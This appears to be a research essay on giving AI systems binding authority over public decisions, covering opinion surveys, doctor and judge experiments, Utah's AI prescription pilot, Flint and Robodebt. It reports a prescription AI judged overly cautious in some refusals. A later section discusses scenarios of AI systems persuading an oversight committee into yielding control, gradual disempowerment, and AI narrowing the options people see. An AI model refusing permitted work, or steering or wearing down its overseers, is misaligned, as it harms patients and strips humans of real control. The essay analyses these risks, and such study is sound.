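The most popular candidate for a specialised ministry was a 40-year-old female academic from a working-class family who belonged to no party, knew her field and would do what citizens wanted. She would win about 66 per cent of contests, compared with about 34 per cent for a 65-year-old male MP from an upper-class family who belonged to a party, lacked expertise and followed parliament. So the favourite expert would obey the public, which is nearly the opposite of how an insulated body works.

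Real technocrats are harder to study. Merler (2019), in *Technocracy, Trust and Democracy*, used the appointment of Mario Monti's government in 2011 as a natural experiment, an event researchers did not arrange but can analyse somewhat like an experiment. Merler reasoned that the appointment could lower Italians' satisfaction with democracy because they would have less say, or raise it because the government might work better. The results suggested that attitudes to technocracy are "more complex than often assumed". Because Monti replaced Silvio Berlusconi, any change in satisfaction could partly reflect Berlusconi's departure.

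### AI that advises and AI that decides

With AI, people distinguish much more sharply between advising and deciding, at least in Britain. In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (*Democracy by algorithm?*, 2025) asked people how much they would support two uses of AI in politics, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Among 990 people in Britain, support averaged 2.12 for AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions and 1.40 for "AI or robots" that decide for politicians. Among 2,117 people in Japan, the averages were 2.48 and 2.21.

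Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible score to AI that decides. But almost half also gave that score to AI that only helps, so a government can't assume the public is happy with its AI systems just because they are advisory. The question was very broad, and some people may have pictured an AI prime minister. We can learn little from their answers about what they would think of software that opens a reservoir gate.

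Experiments that vary the machine's role have found similar results. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2020 experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich. Their German respondents saw decisions as more legitimate when AI supported people than when it replaced them, and consistently regarded fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate. In a later experiment on energy policy, 1,205 Germans thought that human decision-makers working alone gave citizens slightly more say than those working with AI, but rated the two arrangements about equally on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results. Presenting energy as a matter of national security made no significant difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that people will accept more from AI when they feel threatened.

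Three studies in Britain by Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) again found that people wanted AI to support public decisions rather than make them on its own. People were more accepting of AI on subjects that had little to do with ideology, which favours the small mandates most governments would probably start with, such as renewing licences.

None of these experiments separates AI that only advises from AI whose decision stands unless an official vetoes it. This is a serious gap, because the second arrangement is one of the more realistic ways to give a system authority. The closest substitute is a 2024 study, reported in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), in which more than 60 per cent of people would approve of giving AI 25 per cent of the weight in a decision and politicians 75 per cent.

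But it's hard to know what they were approving. Suppose three politicians and an AI system have one vote each, and a proposal needs a majority. If the politicians agree, the system's vote changes nothing. If only two of the three support the proposal, the system can block it by producing a tie. It can't pass anything that most of the politicians oppose. Someone could accept that arrangement and still reject an AI system that decides alone.

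### When the question mentions a cost

Some headline poll results look much more favourable to AI. According to Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?*, IE University in Spain found in 2021 that a majority of Europeans would like AI to replace at least some of their politicians. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked people what help they wanted with civic decisions. For help with spending local taxes, 48 per cent chose AI and 28 per cent chose people. But the respondents rejected AI that would fully replace human decisions.

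People can easily agree that AI should replace "some politicians" because they don't have to say which decision they would give up or what they might lose. Bertsou made the same criticism of a long-running survey question on whether experts should make decisions instead of governments, which she thinks greatly overstates support for expert rule.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people respond to hearing about the risks of using AI in government. They gave 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and the risk assessments behind bail decisions. In some descriptions people did the work, and in others AI did it, with clear benefits. Some of the AI descriptions added a paragraph about one of three risks: the government might come to depend on the AI, citizens might be unable to challenge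 its decisions, or nobody might be able to see how it reached them.

Reading only about AI's benefits raised respondents' trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised their sense of losing control by about a third of a point. Reading about any one of the risks as well raised that sense much more, to about 5.4, compared with 4.14 when human officials did the work. Trust fell below its level for human officials, and about two-thirds of respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

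These results probably exaggerate how people would feel after a proper debate, because the respondents who read about human officials did not get a matching paragraph on human mistakes and delays. Still, the experiment shows that a favourable opinion of AI in government can change within minutes.

People reacted badly to the idea of depending on AI, which is also a problem for the economic case for delegation, because that case needs decisions that are hard to reverse. However, the paragraph they read described the state losing human skills, not a law that was hard to repeal. People might worry less about a binding mandate if the government kept enough trained staff to take over from the AI.

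People may also care about who supplies the system and whether they can appeal. Pickering and colleagues cite a British conjoint experiment in which Laszlo Horvath and colleagues found more support for AI services that were accurate and transparent and had accessible appeals. Support fell when private companies were involved, and governments buy many of their AI systems from private companies.

Researchers had collected most of these answers by the middle of 2025. AI systems have become far more capable since, which could make people more willing to let them decide. But in the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, the people who reacted so strongly to the risks had already read that the AI worked well, so better performance alone may not reassure them.

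### Whom the AI would replace

Opinions also depend on who has the job now. In the summer of 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel asked about 2,500 Americans for *Ad Machina* whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. Because Donald Trump had first appointed the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, the researchers could truthfully link Powell to either party.

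People were more willing to let AI decide after learning that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. *Ad Machina* reports that support rose by over 45 per cent among those whose view of Powell's party changed. In a conference version of the work, DiGiuseppe and colleagues put the effect of believing Powell belonged to the other party at 35 per cent of a standard deviation. If answers followed a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. These figures measure the change in support, so most people could still have opposed letting AI decide.

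Setting interest rates is also the task with the strongest case for binding AI authority under Paul Tucker's conditions. But if people support an AI system because they dislike the other party's appointee, their support may end before the system's mandate does. Binder, Couture and Smit (2025), in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*, found that trust in the central bank was highest among supporters of the president's party in every year from 2001 to 2023. The pattern then changed, and Republicans trusted it less than Democrats did even after a Republican became president in 2025. If support for an AI system depended on similar loyalties, the system could lose many of its supporters after an election even if its decisions stayed the same.

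An AI system may also stop looking neutral once it starts making decisions. Bertsou, Zenklusen and Krishnan found in *Evaluating Expertise* that people broadly agree on what makes someone an expert in the abstract, but disagree much more once they know or can guess the expert's position. After a few dry summers in which an AI system managing a reservoir had released water that turned out to be needed, the farmers would probably think it favored the town.

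### Votes for AI candidates

Because survey answers commit nobody to anything, election results are useful evidence. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, support for a candidate who promised an "AI mayor" fell from one election to the next, to 516 votes in 2022, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions, and won 327 of about 11,000 votes in the primary.

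Little-known candidates without a party usually lose badly, whatever they promise. These candidates also offered AI something close to general executive power, so someone who voted against an AI mayor might still accept AI control of a floodgate. Still, the results suggest that few of the people who tell pollsters they would replace politicians with AI feel strongly enough to vote for it.

### A verdict on politicians, or a wish for expert rule

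People who say they want experts to decide may want expert rule, or they may just be fed up with politicians. In the second case, a popular new government could end the demand for experts without doing anything about expertise.

There is good evidence that distrust matters. Rojon, Pilet and colleagues surveyed 15 countries for *Which political outsiders do Europeans prefer as ministers?* (2023) and found that distrust of politics was a key predictor of wanting ministers from outside it. In Bertsou's experiment, experts made a process more attractive to people with low or medium trust in politics. Her respondents also preferred a referendum to a vote in parliament by about 5 points, which suggests that they did not simply want to leave decisions to those who know most.

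But distrust can't be the whole explanation. Panel and colleagues found that expertise helped candidates in all six countries, including Germany and Britain, where respondents had nothing against party members. Rojon and colleagues found that people who wanted more expertise in government were especially keen on university professors. Many people seem to value knowledge for its own sake, but they can get more of it in government by having experts draw up policies or run ministries. Distrust probably better explains why people want to take the final decision away from politicians.

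Distrust of government doesn't clearly go with support for AI that decides. Pickering and colleagues found no significant link in Britain between trust in government and support for such AI, and in Japan people who trusted the government more were more supportive. They also cite König's survey of Germans about AI that helps with political decisions or replaces the people who make them. People with populist views were sceptical, even though populists tend to dislike politicians. Support was higher among people who judge a democracy mainly by its results.

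This seems to conflict with the American experiment on interest rates, but people may have been answering different questions. The Americans compared AI with one man they associated with the other party. Someone who distrusts the whole government may also distrust the ministers who would buy the AI system and write its instructions. A corruption scandal could therefore make people want professors in the cabinet without making them want AI there.

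### The experiment nobody has run

The reservoir scenario depends on ignored advice making people want the AI to decide. No published experiment appears to have tested whether it does.

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) is the closest study. About 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge had rejected an algorithm's advice to send the driver to prison. In others, the algorithm had recommended probation, or the judge had advice from a probation officer, from both the officer and the algorithm, or from nobody.

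People blamed a judge who ignored an algorithm's warning slightly more than a judge who had no advice, by 6 per cent of the scale. They also blamed a judge who followed the algorithm's bad advice more, by 9 per cent of the scale. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. None of this affected whether people would vote for the judge. When Ozer and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with 1,423 people, the small increases in blame were no longer significant.

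So people held the judge responsible for the death more or less regardless of the advice. If they felt the same about floods, ignoring an AI system's warning would add little to the anger officials would face anyway. The one exception was that, when the judge ignored the algorithm, the people who trusted experts most blamed the judge about a third more than those who trusted experts least. Ignoring advice might therefore matter more in a country where trust in experts is high.

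However, Ozer and colleagues asked about blame, not about who should make such decisions in future. Their story also had only one victim and one warning, and respondents didn't know the record of the algorithm that gave it. To test the reservoir scenario, researchers could show people a flood and randomly vary whether officials had refused an AI system's advice to release water or had received no warning. Both groups would read about the same damage, so any difference in their answers would come from the refusal.

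Other groups could read that the advice came from human hydrologists, or that officials had refused to release water and no storm came. Some should also see the system's full record, including its false alarms. Everyone would then choose whether to change nothing, replace the officials, publish the advice, require officials to explain refusals, make the advice binding by default, or give the AI system or a board of human experts control of the gates. Including new officials and human experts among the choices would help to distinguish anger at politicians, a wish for expert rule, and a wish for AI to decide.

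Suppose 30 per cent of people wanted the AI system to control the gates after a flood without a warning, and 40 per cent wanted this after a refusal. With about 350 people in each group, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the full record calms people down would take a much larger sample. If seeing it cut the effect of the refusal from 10 points to 5, researchers would need about 2,800 people in each of four groups for the same chance of detecting the reduction. They should also ask everyone again a few months later, because a legislature would probably take at least that long to change the law.

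## What officials do with AI advice: overriding it and rubber-stamping it

Critics make two opposite complaints about officials who receive AI advice. One is that officials override good advice too often, so governments should let the systems decide alone. The other is that officials rubber-stamp the advice, approving it without really checking it, so the systems already hold much of the power even though no legislature voted to give it to them. Studies of doctors, judges and civil servants support parts of both complaints, and sometimes the same people make both mistakes.

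### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine offers the best evidence on overrides, because researchers can give the same cases to doctors, to an AI system, and to doctors using the system.

In April 2026, for an updated version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested 101 American generalist doctors on cases drawn from real requests for specialist advice. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Plans lost marks for including harmful steps and leaving out useful ones.

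The doctors scored higher with AI, but lower than many AI systems working alone. The chat records help explain why. GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate steps that the doctors left out of their plans. Doctors who used it sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and some never used it.

The doctors had also thought of things that the system missed, so the case for removing them is weaker than it seems. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have beaten either alone. The AI systems were also not very safe by themselves. Following a model's recommendations directly could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model, mostly because the recommendations left something out. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37 per cent.

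How the advice reaches the doctor also matters. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without scored 74 per cent, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 doctors with the same cases and marking scheme, but they had to paste each whole case into the system, which was set up to point out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed. The doctors scored 75 per cent on their own, 82 per cent when the system gave a second opinion, and 85 per cent when it gave its opinion first. The system alone scored 87 per cent in the detailed results (the abstract gives 90), which was not significantly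 better than the doctors who used it. Using the system therefore closed most of the gap between its score and the doctors', while the doctors kept the power to decide.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments from many fields in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. If AI systems keep improving, more decisions will fall into the second group.

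### What an accuracy score leaves out

A score can count an override as a mistake when the official was pursuing a goal it doesn't measure. Wu and colleagues told their expert raters to consider only medical harm to the patient, not cost. But *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites research in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating doctors did, at a higher projected cost. A doctor who skips a scan of marginal value may lose marks for doing what a health service with a limited budget wants.

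Written cases also remove one of the best reasons for an override, which is that the doctor knows something the system doesn't. In a real clinic the doctor can see that the patient is confused or short of breath, just as a river official may know that a gauge has broken. These trials therefore probably underestimate how useful overrides are.

Average performance can also hide where a system makes its mistakes. The AI system in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave good advice overall but did worse on complex cases. Someone who overrode it only in those cases could improve decisions a lot, even if the system performed better than they did on average.

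Missing outcomes cause a subtler problem. Bail records show whether released defendants came back to court, but not whether jailed defendants would have. Suppose the files of 100 defendants look much the same, a judge releases 40 of them, and 10 of the 40 miss their court date. An algorithm that learns from these records will predict that a quarter of the whole group would do the same. But the judge may have jailed the other 60 for good reasons that never reached the files, and perhaps half of them would have missed their court date. The algorithm would then look accurate on the 40 whose outcomes we know while badly underestimating the risk for the other 60.

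Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using about 750,000 bail cases from New York City. Cases there go to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. If, for example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, the researchers can let the algorithm pick 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The lenient judge released all 90, so the outcomes are known for whichever 80 remain.

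Comparisons of this kind supported the main estimate that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed court dates. Both figures came from simulations that assumed judges would follow the algorithm every time.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could see an algorithm's recommendations and sometimes overrode them. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

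A court could let only its good judges override the AI, but it would need a long record to identify them. A judge who is right in 13 of 20 overrides may look skilled, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 13 per cent of the time. A river authority has the advantage that it can score every refusal, because its officials' decisions don't affect whether a storm comes. But if it gets only 20 recommendations in a decade, it will take a very long time to find out which officials to trust.

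### Utah's prescription renewals

Governments could respond to studies like these by removing people from decisions. Utah has made the clearest move in that direction so far, though mostly for other reasons.

In January 2026 the state agreed to let an AI service called Doctronic renew prescriptions and waived rules that reserve this work for licensed professionals. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that a renewal costs the patient $4 and that about 190 medicines are eligible.

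The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes a system that may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if the patient already takes it for a chronic condition. The system may not start or change a treatment or handle controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If that goes well, a doctor instead reviews each renewal soon afterwards. The system has full binding authority only in the last phase, when doctors check just a random sample.

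*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as a response to a shortage of providers and the cost of getting a renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also cites a hoped-for reduction in clinicians' workload. These arguments concern cost and convenience, and would apply even if doctors never overrode good AI advice.

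The state did reject human advice. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused, pointing out that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the board served in an "advisory capacity". It has since set up a working group with the board.

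In August, a doctor was still approving each prescription renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97 per cent. Doctors called the system overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases where it declined to renew, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more.

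A high rate of agreement with the system is a risky reason to remove the doctor, because rubber-stamping produces it too. If 10 of every 100 recommended renewals are mistakes, a doctor who catches 8 of them will agree with the system 92 per cent of the time. A doctor who signs everything will agree 100 per cent of the time, so the system will look more ready to work alone when the worse doctor is checking it. Utah's doctors clearly weren't signing everything, but the 97 per cent figure counts a renewal as appropriate even if one of the two doctors disagreed. Testers would learn more by mixing in some renewals they know are wrong and counting how many the doctors catch.

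The real record is also small. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received from January to September, and that both reviewing doctors disagreed with it on safety grounds in 13 cases. Utah has nonetheless moved on to harder decisions. In October it added a pilot involving first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

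### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Governments mostly rely on a person to catch an algorithm's errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for such a check. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Others emphasise that officials can override the algorithm, or require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

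Green found that policies requiring officials to check algorithms rarely cite evidence that people can do this, and that most research suggests they can't do it reliably. He thinks the policies can even make things worse, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, then blame that official when the algorithm fails. He would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the human check works, and get public approval before using it.

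Experimental results are more mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. They ran three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. In all three experiments, they followed the algorithm no more than they followed the human expert.

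Participants in the second experiment did show selective adherence, meaning they followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype, whether it came from a person or a machine. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern, possibly because a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had just made them more careful.

These results show only that people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert, not that they check algorithms well. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations didn't eliminate the problem.

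*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) calculates the net benefit of AI advice by subtracting a misleading rate from a correction rate. The correction rate is the share of wrong diagnoses that doctors corrected after seeing the advice, and the misleading rate is the share of right diagnoses that they changed to wrong ones. The net benefit can be positive even when the advice makes doctors less accurate, because good doctors have more right diagnoses to lose than wrong ones to correct. If a doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases, a correction rate of 50 per cent means that 10 mistakes are fixed, while a misleading rate of 20 per cent means that 16 are created. The net benefit is 30 percentage points, but the doctor's accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 74.

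Most experiments are also too short to show what happens once people get used to a system. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research, which found that people who got direct answers, instead of help with thinking a problem through, relied on the system more over time. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. By contrast, the doctors in Everett's trial made better practical decisions when the AI went first. The arrangement that gives the best results at first may still leave people less able to notice errors later.

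### Why a sensible official stops checking

Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority shows how power can move to an adviser without laziness, deception or a change in the law. In a simple version, a river official has the legal right to decide but has to investigate to find out which decision is best. Let E be the chance that she finds out, and let the cost of her effort be ½E². The system finds the decision it would choose with probability e. If she finds the best decision herself, she gets a benefit of 1. If she doesn't and approves the system's choice instead, she gets α, which is higher the more closely its aims match hers. If neither finds an answer, she gets nothing. On average, she gets

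E + (1 − E)αe − ½E²

which is highest when E = 1 − αe. The better the system is, and the closer its aims are to hers, the less she should investigate. The system's real authority is the chance that its choice prevails, which is (1 − E)e.

| The system | She decides from her own knowledge | The system's choice prevails | Her average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often uninformed (e = 0.5, α = 0.8) | 60% | 20% | 0.58 |
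| Well informed (e = 0.95, α = 0.8) | 24% | 72% | 0.79 |
| Well informed, with very similar aims (e = 0.95, α = 0.95) | 10% | 86% | 0.91 |

She has the same legal power in every row, and the less of it she uses, the better off she is. So rubber-stamping can be a reasonable response to good advice. But she has to guess α. If she believes it is 0.95 when it is 0.3, she will investigate successfully only 10 per cent of the time, and her average benefit will be 0.35. If she had known the true value, she would have put in enough effort to succeed about 72 per cent of the time, and her average benefit would have been 0.54. She is unlikely to discover her mistake unless she investigates.

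Aghion and Tirole also gave a reason for handing over formal authority. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has little reason to look for good ideas, so giving him the decision makes him work harder. An AI system presumably does the same analysis whether or not anyone will follow its advice. Granting it formal authority therefore lacks one of the main benefits, which makes governments more likely to leave the law unchanged while real authority shifts to the system.

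### The committee that stopped objecting

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, shows where this could end. By July 2028, in one version of the story, superintelligent AI systems obey a human Oversight Committee. Whenever members object, the systems patiently explain why the objection is wrong, and the members eventually agree. They stop objecting because it only wastes time. When the systems negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart, the committee lets it through. This is what Kokotajlo calls a decision handoff, although the committee still has all its original powers.

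The committee may have given up too soon. After 20 failed objections in a row, it might still be reasonable to give the next one about a 1 in 22 chance of being right. If an objection takes a day and a correct one prevents damage as bad as losing 100 days, the members should continue until they have failed about 98 times in a row. If a treaty is at stake, they should probably keep objecting indefinitely.

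The committee's record is also poor evidence, because its members learned that they were wrong from the systems they were supposed to oversee. Mistaken but very persuasive systems would have produced the same record. The members needed to see how some of the disputed decisions turned out, or to hear from advisers who didn't depend on those systems.

### Losing control gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same thing could happen to a whole society. In their view, governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and will need people less if AI systems do more of the work. Citizens could then lose most of their influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

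*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this might happen inside government. In this scenario, visible crises draw attention away from slower, larger dangers. Each crisis also uses up the money and expert staff needed for prevention, until nobody is left who could challenge the AI systems. The systems keep applying the values people gave them at the start, even after the public's values have changed. People still vote and hold formal authority, but the important choices happen elsewhere.

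A river authority could go through all of this on a small scale. After a flood, it might move its hydrologists to repair work, rely on the system for forecasts and not replace the hydrologists who retire. Ten years later, nobody on the staff would be able to recognise a bad recommendation, and the system would still be using the value somebody once put on a flooded house.

In Sahoo's simulations, it takes 15 to 20 years for human capacity to fall too low to recover, or 25 to 35 years if people can formally contest decisions and the government has to give serious problems a minimum of attention. These estimates come from a model, not from the history of any government, so they deserve little weight. The loss of skills is easier to believe, and a government could check for it by counting how many of its staff can still do the work unaided. Sahoo would protect the budgets of bodies that work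 on prevention and reserve some major decisions for human deliberation, even if that is slower, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes three ways people could lose control of shared decisions. AI systems could replace the people who decide, or join them, as SKAI has reportedly done on a board in Kazakhstan. They could also choose which options people see. Boudreaux considers the last the most subtle, because officials who choose freely among three plans for a reservoir may never learn that the system left out a fourth.

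Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations. A falling rate is a useful warning, but it can also mean that the advice has improved. A low rate doesn't prove that people have lost control, either. Shareholders rarely overrule a company's managers, yet the managers know that shareholders can replace them. A low rate is much more worrying if people could no longer tell when they should object.

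### When each problem is more likely

Whether officials ignore advice or rubber-stamp it seems to depend a lot on which takes less effort. Wu's doctors had to open a chat window and ask questions, so they could ignore the advice by doing nothing. An official who receives a finished decision and a button marked "approve" has to do extra work to reject it. The Australian government's automated debt system went further, sending notices unless someone stepped in.

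The number of decisions matters too. Kenneth Clarke overruled the Governor of the Bank of England several times, but he made only one interest-rate decision a month, had strong views and cared about the result. A clerk with hundreds of similar cases a day can't give each one that much attention. Fear of blame can lead officials to approve everything, if the press will attack them for rejecting the system's advice, or to refuse, if they will have to face angry farmers after a needless release.

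A law that gives an AI system binding authority would change the most outcomes where decisions are rare, public and contested, such as a large release of water before an election. People are also most likely to disagree about goals in those decisions. The law might change very few outcomes for licence renewals and routine tax checks, because officials already approve nearly all of the system's advice.

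The law could still matter a great deal in those routine cases. A mandate might even reduce the system's power, because it can limit what the system may decide, and no such limit applies to an adviser whose every recommendation is approved. Suppose officials have approved 199 of the last 200 releases that the system recommended, and the authority runs a drill with 20 bad recommendations mixed in. If the officials caught 15, the authority would have good reason to keep them in charge. If they caught only one, the system would already be controlling the gates, and a legal limit on how much water it could release would protect the farmers better than the officials' approval does.

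## Holding a binding decision-maker to account and taking its power back

A legal limit on an AI system's authority protects people only if someone notices when the system goes wrong and can stop it. Governments have failed at this even with decision-makers that were much easier to understand than a modern AI model. In Flint, Michigan, unelected managers ran a city whose water became unsafe, and in Australia an automated system billed people for debts they didn't owe.

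### Flint's water

Michigan law let the governor put an emergency manager in charge of a city in financial trouble, with the powers of its mayor and council. Flint, a city of nearly 100,000 people, had a series of these managers from December 2011 to April 2015. To save money while it waited for a new pipeline, the city stopped buying treated water from Detroit on 25 April 2014 and began using the Flint River. The council had voted to join the pipeline but never voted to use the river. State regulators wrongly told the city that it didn't yet need to treat the water to stop it corroding the pipes, and lead from old pipes got into people's homes.

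Residents complained about the water within weeks, and in October 2014 General Motors stopped using it at an engine plant because it rusted the parts. But nobody who noticed the problem could make the manager act. In January 2015 Detroit offered to reconnect the city with no reconnection fee, and the manager, Jerry Ambrose, declined. In March the council voted 7 to 1 to return to Detroit's water. The vote had no legal force, and Ambrose, citing the cost, called it "incomprehensible".

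Flint switched back on 16 October 2015, after a local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, found that the share of young children with raised levels of lead in their blood had gone up from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent. The city had used the river for almost 18 months, including nearly seven months after the council's vote. At least 12 people died in an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease during that time.

The managers based their decisions on the cost of Detroit's water and the regulators' assurances. In March 2016 a task force appointed by the governor concluded that the state's environment department was mainly to blame, but that the emergency managers, not elected officials, had chosen the river. An elected council would have heard the same bad advice and might have made the same switch. The clearest harm from the managers' binding authority came later, when the city's elected representatives wanted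 to reverse the decision and couldn't.

Punishing anyone was very difficult. Prosecutors charged 15 people from 2016 onwards, and seven of them pleaded no contest to minor offences. A new team dropped the other cases in 2019 and charged nine people in 2021, including the former governor, Rick Snyder, and two of the emergency managers. Michigan's supreme court then ruled that the prosecutors had used an invalid procedure, and the last cases failed in 2023 without a trial. The state paid $600 million of a $626 million settlement with residents, so taxpayers bore most of the penalty.

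### Australia's automated debts

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that removed human review from debt notices, ran from 2015 to 2019. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half. The system would count A$1,000 of income in each fortnight of the second half, when the student earned nothing. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the student would get a bill for A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, despite owing nothing. The student would then have to prove the bill was wrong, perhaps with payslips several years old.

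In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

The method was simple enough for anyone to check with a pocket calculator, and some officials knew early on that it was probably illegal. A government lawyer had advised in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average didn't prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, and the department didn't appeal to its higher division, which did publish its decisions. Instead, the department dropped or recalculated the debts in those cases and kept sending notices to everyone else. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court.

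A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". It found that the proposal ministers approved had left out the need to change the law, and that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It could fine or demote those still in the public service but not those who had left. In 2025 the national anti-corruption commission reversed an earlier decision and agreed to investigate six people. The government also agreed that year to pay victims A$475 million, on top of A$112 million from an earlier settlement.

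In Flint and in Australia, checks failed even though people could see what was wrong, because those who found the mistake had no power over those making it. A government could fix part of this problem in an AI system's mandate. For example, if a tribunal finds the system's method unlawful in one case, the law could suspend the method in every similar case until a higher court rules. People also often worry that nobody will be able to see how an AI system reaches its decisions, which Rost argues would make several checks on a very capable system fail together.

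The two cases also set a low standard for AI to meet, because most of the people responsible lost very little, even though their careers and reputations were at stake. But both cases are famous because they went badly, so they don't show how often binding authority ends this way.

### When politicians take power back

Michigan's voters repealed the state's emergency management law in a referendum in November 2012, before Flint switched its water supply, but the legislature passed a similar law within weeks. The new law included some spending, which under the state's constitution protected it from another referendum. Even after the last manager left Flint in 2015, the terms of a state loan barred the city from going back to Detroit's water without the state's permission.

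Elected officials take back or weaken powers they have given to insulated bodies, known as de-delegation, less often than politicians' complaints about such bodies would suggest. In *Reversing delegation?*, Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022) brought together studies of European regulators, Latin American central banks, human rights courts, the World Trade Organization and the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. They chose bodies that had faced strong political attacks, where de-delegation seemed most likely. Even so, most lost little of their independence, and many gained powers.

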